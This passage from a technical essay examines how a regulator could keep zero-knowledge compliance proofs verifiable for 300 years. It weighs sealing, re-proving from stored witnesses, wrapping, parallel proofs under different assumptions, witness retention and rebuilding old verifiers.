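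| Have the archive re-sign the old proofs | Succeeds | Succeeds unless the old proof has a date before 2050 |

No single route stops both forgers in every case. Sealing needs the least computation and no private data, so the regulator should start with it on the first day.

### Sealing a proof with its verifier

The seal has to cover the verifying key as well as the proof. In the small example used earlier, modulo 101, the proof (10, 20, 35) passed for the public value 50. The verifier first multiplies the public value by a point in the verifying key. If someone replaces that point with 85 times itself, the same proof passes for the public value 60, because 60 × 85 leaves a remainder of 50. This forgery requires no trapdoor or quantum computer, but it works only if the court doesn't know which key was in force.

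Each leaf of the daily tree should therefore be a hash of the operator's name, the statement, the proof, and the hashes of the verifier, circuit and parameters. The regulator should also give every operator a fixed place in the tree and put a marker there on any day the operator files nothing. Otherwise an operator that skipped a day in 2040 could claim in 2060 that the archive had lost its proof.

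In *Proof in a Bottle*, Jakobsson and Finlow-Bates (2026) apply the same idea to secret sharing. The dealer splits a secret into shares and publishes Pedersen commitments so that the recipients can check that their shares are consistent. A dealer with a quantum computer could later open those commitments to different shares. To prevent this, the dealer also hashes each share with a random string and publishes the hashes on a public ledger while the commitments are still secure.

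Two of the limits that Jakobsson and Finlow-Bates state also apply to the regulator. Shares first published after the quantum computer exists are not protected, because their dealer could have made them inconsistent from the start. The ledger must also move to post-quantum signatures in time, and add enough new history on top of the old entries that nobody can rewrite them. The archive's own dates depend on similarly timely renewal.

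Sealing does not stop the forger of 2040, whose false proof goes into the tree with the rest.

### Re-proving from the stored witness

Re-proving with a corrected circuit can expose that forgery. *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) shows how a migration can rely on a stored secret. The owner of an Ethereum wallet proves knowledge of the seed from which the wallet derived its elliptic-curve key. A thief with a quantum computer may be able to compute the key, but would have to reverse a hash function to recover the seed. The proof covers six evaluations of a hash-based function and three elliptic-curve multiplications. It starts at 1.35 megabytes, and two layers of recursion compress it to fit into one transaction without a pairing-based wrapper.

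In a compliance archive, the witness serves the same purpose as the seed. The operator uses it to make a new proof that the data behind the 2040 commitment obeyed the rule. The commitment must have been dated, though the date of the old proof no longer matters. If nobody dated the commitment, the operator can invent a day of lawful computation in 2060, commit to it, and prove a true statement about the invented data.

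The commitment must also still bind the operator to one set of data. KZG and Pedersen commitments would no longer do that, so the regulator should require an ordinary hash of the witness as well. The new proof then has to recompute that hash, which would take about two and a half minutes for a 10-gigabyte witness at the speed reported for leanVM (500,000 runs of Keccak's core function a second).

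By 2050 the archive would hold about 88 million proofs. If each took 10 seconds to redo on one machine, six machines could finish in five years. If each took 15 minutes, as a proof of one pass through the 13-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier does, finishing in five years would require about 500 machines. Fewer machines will probably be needed, since Kadianakis reports that the cost of proving an Ethereum block dropped 45-fold in about a year.

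If every proof system failed, a court could still rerun the computation from the witness. *EIP-8025* (von Daniels, 2026) proposes a similar fallback for Ethereum while it introduces proofs. Some validators would check blocks by proof but continue re-executing the transactions, and would rely on that result if the proofs were late or faulty. Rerunning the computation requires no hardness assumption beyond the one for the hash that ties the witness to its date, but it does require showing the private data to whoever reruns it.

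### Wrapping and re-signing add nothing to an undated proof

An archive without witnesses might instead try to wrap its old proofs, by running the old verifier inside a new, secure proof system and proving that the verifier accepted them. Such a proof would be worthless as evidence, even if everything in it were true.

The small Groth16 example shows why. Its verifier accepts three numbers a, b and c if

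ab = 77 + 3ℓ + 5c (modulo 101),

where ℓ is the public value. For any ℓ, a forger can choose a and b freely, and exactly one c fits. There are therefore 101 × 101 = 10,201 accepted proofs for every public value, whether the statement about it is true or false. The wrapper shows only that somebody knows one of them. That was convincing while nobody could find one without a witness, but after 2050 anyone with the trapdoor can.

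An argument, unlike a proof, is sound only if the prover's computing power is limited, a distinction *A Review of zk-SNARKs* (2022) also sets out. Wrapping an old argument in a stronger one does not restore that limit once provers have exceeded it.

Making the wrapper before 2050 helps only if someone also dates it before 2050, and in that case the archive could have dated the old proof directly. Wrapping is still convenient. If the archive has already sealed a day's 10,000 hash-based proofs, one 300-kilobyte wrapper can show that all of them pass. Wrappers for the whole 300 years would take up 33 gigabytes, compared with 329 terabytes for the proofs themselves, and later courts could avoid running the old software. The archive should keep the original proofs in case the wrapper's circuit contains an error.

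Re-signing has the same limitation. If an archivist signs a forged proof in 2060, the proof is still false even though the signature is genuine. At Kao's speeds, signing all 1.1 billion proofs with ML-DSA-65 would take two and a half days on one core and add 3.6 terabytes. Signing only the daily roots with the far slower SLH-DSA would take six hours and add 861 megabytes. The regulator can therefore use the hash-based scheme instead of trusting structured lattices for the sake of speed.

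### Requiring two proofs from the start

Two proofs of the same statement under different assumptions protect even an undated filing, as long as one of the assumptions holds. They can also catch software mistakes. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, mention a forged withdrawal in September 2026 that cost the Payy protocol about $1.9 million. The fault was in the proof system beneath Payy's circuit, which was itself correct. A second proof from unrelated software would probably have stopped the withdrawal.

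Hash-based proofs of 300 kilobytes each and lattice-based proofs of 100 kilobytes each would together take up 438 terabytes over the 300 years. The operator would also have to do the proving twice, which would probably cost more than the disks.

Ethereum's developers have considered a looser rule. CryptoSlate reports that the working assumption for optional proofs is that a validator accepts a block once it has verified three of five proofs, each from a different implementation of Ethereum's rules. Without that tolerance, one faulty prover could halt the network, but it also means a forger has to defeat only three systems. An archive can wait a few days while an operator repairs its software, so every required proof should have to pass.

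### The chance that every proof fails together

A simple model shows roughly how much extra proofs help. Its numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose each assumption has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, independently of the others, and the regulator needs five years to replace one that fails. The regulator has no sound proof for new filings if the last intact assumption fails while it is still replacing all the others.

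With one proof, the chance of at least one failure in 300 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent. With two, either can fail last, and the chance that the other failed in the preceding five years is about 5 percent. The yearly chance that both fail within five years of each other is therefore 2 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. With three, the yearly chance that all fail within five years is 3 × 0.01 × 0.05², or about 1 in 13,000.

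| Parallel proofs | Chance that all fail together in 300 years | Average time without a sound proof | Filings in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 15 years | 55 million |
| 2 | 26% | 9 months | 2.7 million |
| 3 | 2% | 2 weeks | 140,000 |

The last two columns are averages over many imagined histories. In most histories with three proofs, the regulator is never without a sound one.

The results depend heavily on how quickly the regulator can act. Martin reports that Britain's deadline for moving its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, four years away, so five years would be reasonably quick. NIST estimated that past transitions took 10 to 20 years. If each replacement took 15 years, the chance of joint failure would be almost 60 percent for two proofs and just under 20 percent for three.

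The 1 percent rate is harder to defend. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, followed the 69 schemes that entered NIST's post-quantum competition in 2017. He counted a scheme as broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher. He reports that 48 percent were broken by November 2023, which works out at about 10 percent a year. Of the schemes not broken during the first round, 25 percent were broken later, or about 6 percent a year. Of the schemes NIST chose for the second round, 36 percent were broken, so being chosen did not indicate that a scheme would last longer.

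At 6 percent a year, even three parallel proofs would almost certainly fail together at some point in 300 years. But the schemes Bernstein studied were new, and many of the breaks he counted only take a scheme below its security target without making an attack practical. Older problems should fail less often, and some may never fail, which a constant yearly rate doesn't allow for. One percent a year is plausible for a well-studied assumption but far too low for a scheme only a few years old.

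### What could break several proofs at once

Independence is the weakest part of the model. If there is also a 0.1 percent chance each year of an event that defeats every proof, whatever its assumption, the 300-year risk rises from 26 to 45 percent with two proofs and from 2 to 28 percent with three. Three proofs would then carry about the same risk as two proofs without such an event.

Different proof systems can fail together if they share a hash function. Hash-based and lattice-based proofs normally both use one for the Fiat-Shamir step, so someone who breaks a shared function may be able to forge both. The operator should use a different hash function for each, such as Keccak and SHA-256. Groth16 avoids this problem because its challenges come from the setup, but it is pairing-based, and after the warnings of December 2026 a pairing-based proof is a poor choice for a third safeguard.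 The regulator has no established third family to use instead, so 26 percent is a more realistic starting point than 2 percent. CIRG sees a similar shortage in encryption and signatures, and urges NIST to standardise more varied designs even if they are less efficient.

Programmers also make the same mistakes independently. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports one error in six separately built systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Each sometimes left public claims out of the hash used to derive the challenges, so a cheat could adjust those claims afterwards and get a false statement accepted. Their developers have since fixed the error. An operator who had filed proofs from two of these systems would have gained little from the second.

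Shared code has a similar effect. The Scroll Security Council, which can make emergency changes to the Ethereum rollup Scroll, had to upgrade it after the developers of Plonky3 found two bugs in their code for checking hash-based proofs. Scroll used the OpenVM prover, which depends on Plonky3. The wallet design described above also depends on Plonky3.

Compilers are another shared component. Tan and colleagues collected 88 known bugs that make a compiler translate a Rust program incorrectly, and tested them on SP1 and Jolt, two zkVMs with different proof systems. The bugs caused wrong outputs in 48 cases on SP1 and 46 on Jolt. Fifteen bugs in the main Rust compiler affected both. Each system would correctly prove that the compiled program ran, but both proofs would contain the same wrong answer. Such errors rarely happen by accident in existing programs, but Tan and colleagues showed that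 a code contributor can trigger them deliberately.

Two circuits for each rule, written by separate teams and compiled with different tools, would reduce this risk. Their results might differ near a legal threshold because they round numbers differently, so the regulator should decide beforehand how large a difference to tolerate. If both teams misread the law in the same way, cryptography won't reveal the mistake, but an outside measurement might when the rule concerns a total that can be checked independently, such as metered electricity.

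Mathematical advances may also come in clusters. Only two days separated Anthropic's lattice algorithm from the US warning about cryptography already in use. If two assumptions each failed at random once a century, both would fail within a week of each other about once in 260,000 years. The comparison is loose because, as far as the public knows, neither discovery was a failure as the model defines it. But Britain's cyber agency says the discoveries were unrelated, and the most likely reason for the timing is that the same new tools are searching everywhere at once.

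In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was at first surprised by the official advice, because newer algorithms have had less study and may be more exposed to attacks found by AI. That worry still applies to an archive that moves everything to one recent scheme.

### How long to keep the witnesses

Stored witnesses are the only remedy for a circuit error, but they are also the greatest privacy risk. A witness may contain a mortgage applicant's whole application, while an archive of perfectly zero-knowledge proofs reveals nothing about the applicant. Geihs and Buchmann recommend secret sharing from the first day.

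Sharing is practical only if the witnesses are fairly small. At 10 gigabytes each, they would total 11 exabytes after 300 years, and four institutions holding shares would need 44 exabytes in total. Operators can reduce the storage by depositing only the inputs and the program. The circuit works in whole numbers, so anyone who reruns it gets exactly the same intermediate values. If the inputs take up 100 megabytes, the total falls to 110 petabytes before sharing.

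The regulator could also delete most witnesses after ten years. The two Zcash flaws were discovered about one and a half years and four years after they entered the live system, so ten years would have covered both. The archive would then never hold more than 3.7 petabytes of inputs, or about 15 petabytes of shares. But two cases are weak evidence that ten years is long enough. If an error stayed hidden for 30 years, nearly all the early witnesses would be gone by the time it was discovered.

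To guard against that, the archive could permanently keep a random 1 percent of the private data. A root published some time after each filing could determine whether that filing's data is kept, so that an operator couldn't know in advance when it was safe to cheat. An operator that filed 300 false proofs would have a 95 percent chance of leaving at least one in the sample, but one that cheated on a single important day would probably escape. The sample would take up about 1.1 petabytes before sharing, and the other 99 percent of the private data would no longer exist to be stolen.

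How long to keep witnesses depends on the rule. For medical data, the regulator may prefer to delete them early and rely on two sealed proofs. For a limit on dangerous computations, where one false filing could matter a great deal, the regulator has a stronger case for keeping every witness.

### Rebuilding a verifier in 2326

A court in 2326 will probably have no machine that runs today's software. It could write a new verifier from the published papers, but OtterSec warns that such papers often describe the interactive conversation and omit exactly what goes into each Fiat-Shamir hash. A verifier rebuilt from the paper alone might reject honest proofs or, worse, accept false ones. For each version of the system, the archive therefore needs to keep:

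- the legal rule, the exact statement that the circuit proves and an explanation of how they correspond;
- the source code, the compiled circuit or program, and the compiler that produced it;
- the verifying key, the parameters and any ceremony transcript;
- the order and format of every value that enters a hash, down to the order of the bytes;
- the verifier's source code, and a copy compiled for a very simple processor;
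- honest proofs that the verifier should accept and false ones that it should reject;
- the dates on which the regulator approved the version, and a list of its known faults.

The processor matters because future engineers will have to emulate it. The basic version of RISC-V, an open design, has only 40 instructions, and its description would fit in a short printed manual. A verifier compiled for it needs no operating system if it only reads a file and outputs yes or no.

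Tan and colleagues explain why both the source code and the compiled program must be kept. A zkVM's proof refers to the compiled program, which is hard to read, while a court will want to know what the source code required. An engineer who has the original compiler can confirm that the source code produces the compiled program. If a bug is later found in that compiler, the engineer can recompile the source code with a corrected version and compare the results. In 447 of the 552 comparisons that Tan and colleagues made, the two compilers produced identical programs, which rules out any effect on the old proofs without opening any witnesses.

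The test files should include false proofs because an unsound verifier can still accept honest ones. All six systems that OtterSec examined could pass ordinary tests, which use an honest prover.

The archive also has to keep verifier versions known to be faulty. Scroll's repair changed its verifying key, and proofs made for the old key don't pass under the new one. If the regulator threw away the old verifier, it could no longer check the honest filings from that period. A participant in the online discussion of *EIP-8025* suggested that each proof name its proving system and its program separately, since fixes will change both. Sealing those names in the daily tree would prevent anyone from changing them later.

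This material takes up little space compared with the proofs. A new one-gigabyte version every six months would produce 600 versions over the 300 years, adding less than 0.2 percent to an archive of hash-based proofs. Keeping them intelligible is harder. Kadianakis writes that teams combine their layers of recursion "in custom ways, with lots of glue in between", and such details are easily lost when a team breaks up. Every 25 years, the regulator could have engineers who have never seen the software rebuild an old verifier using only the archive. If their version fails the stored tests, some of the original programmers may still be alive to explain what is missing.
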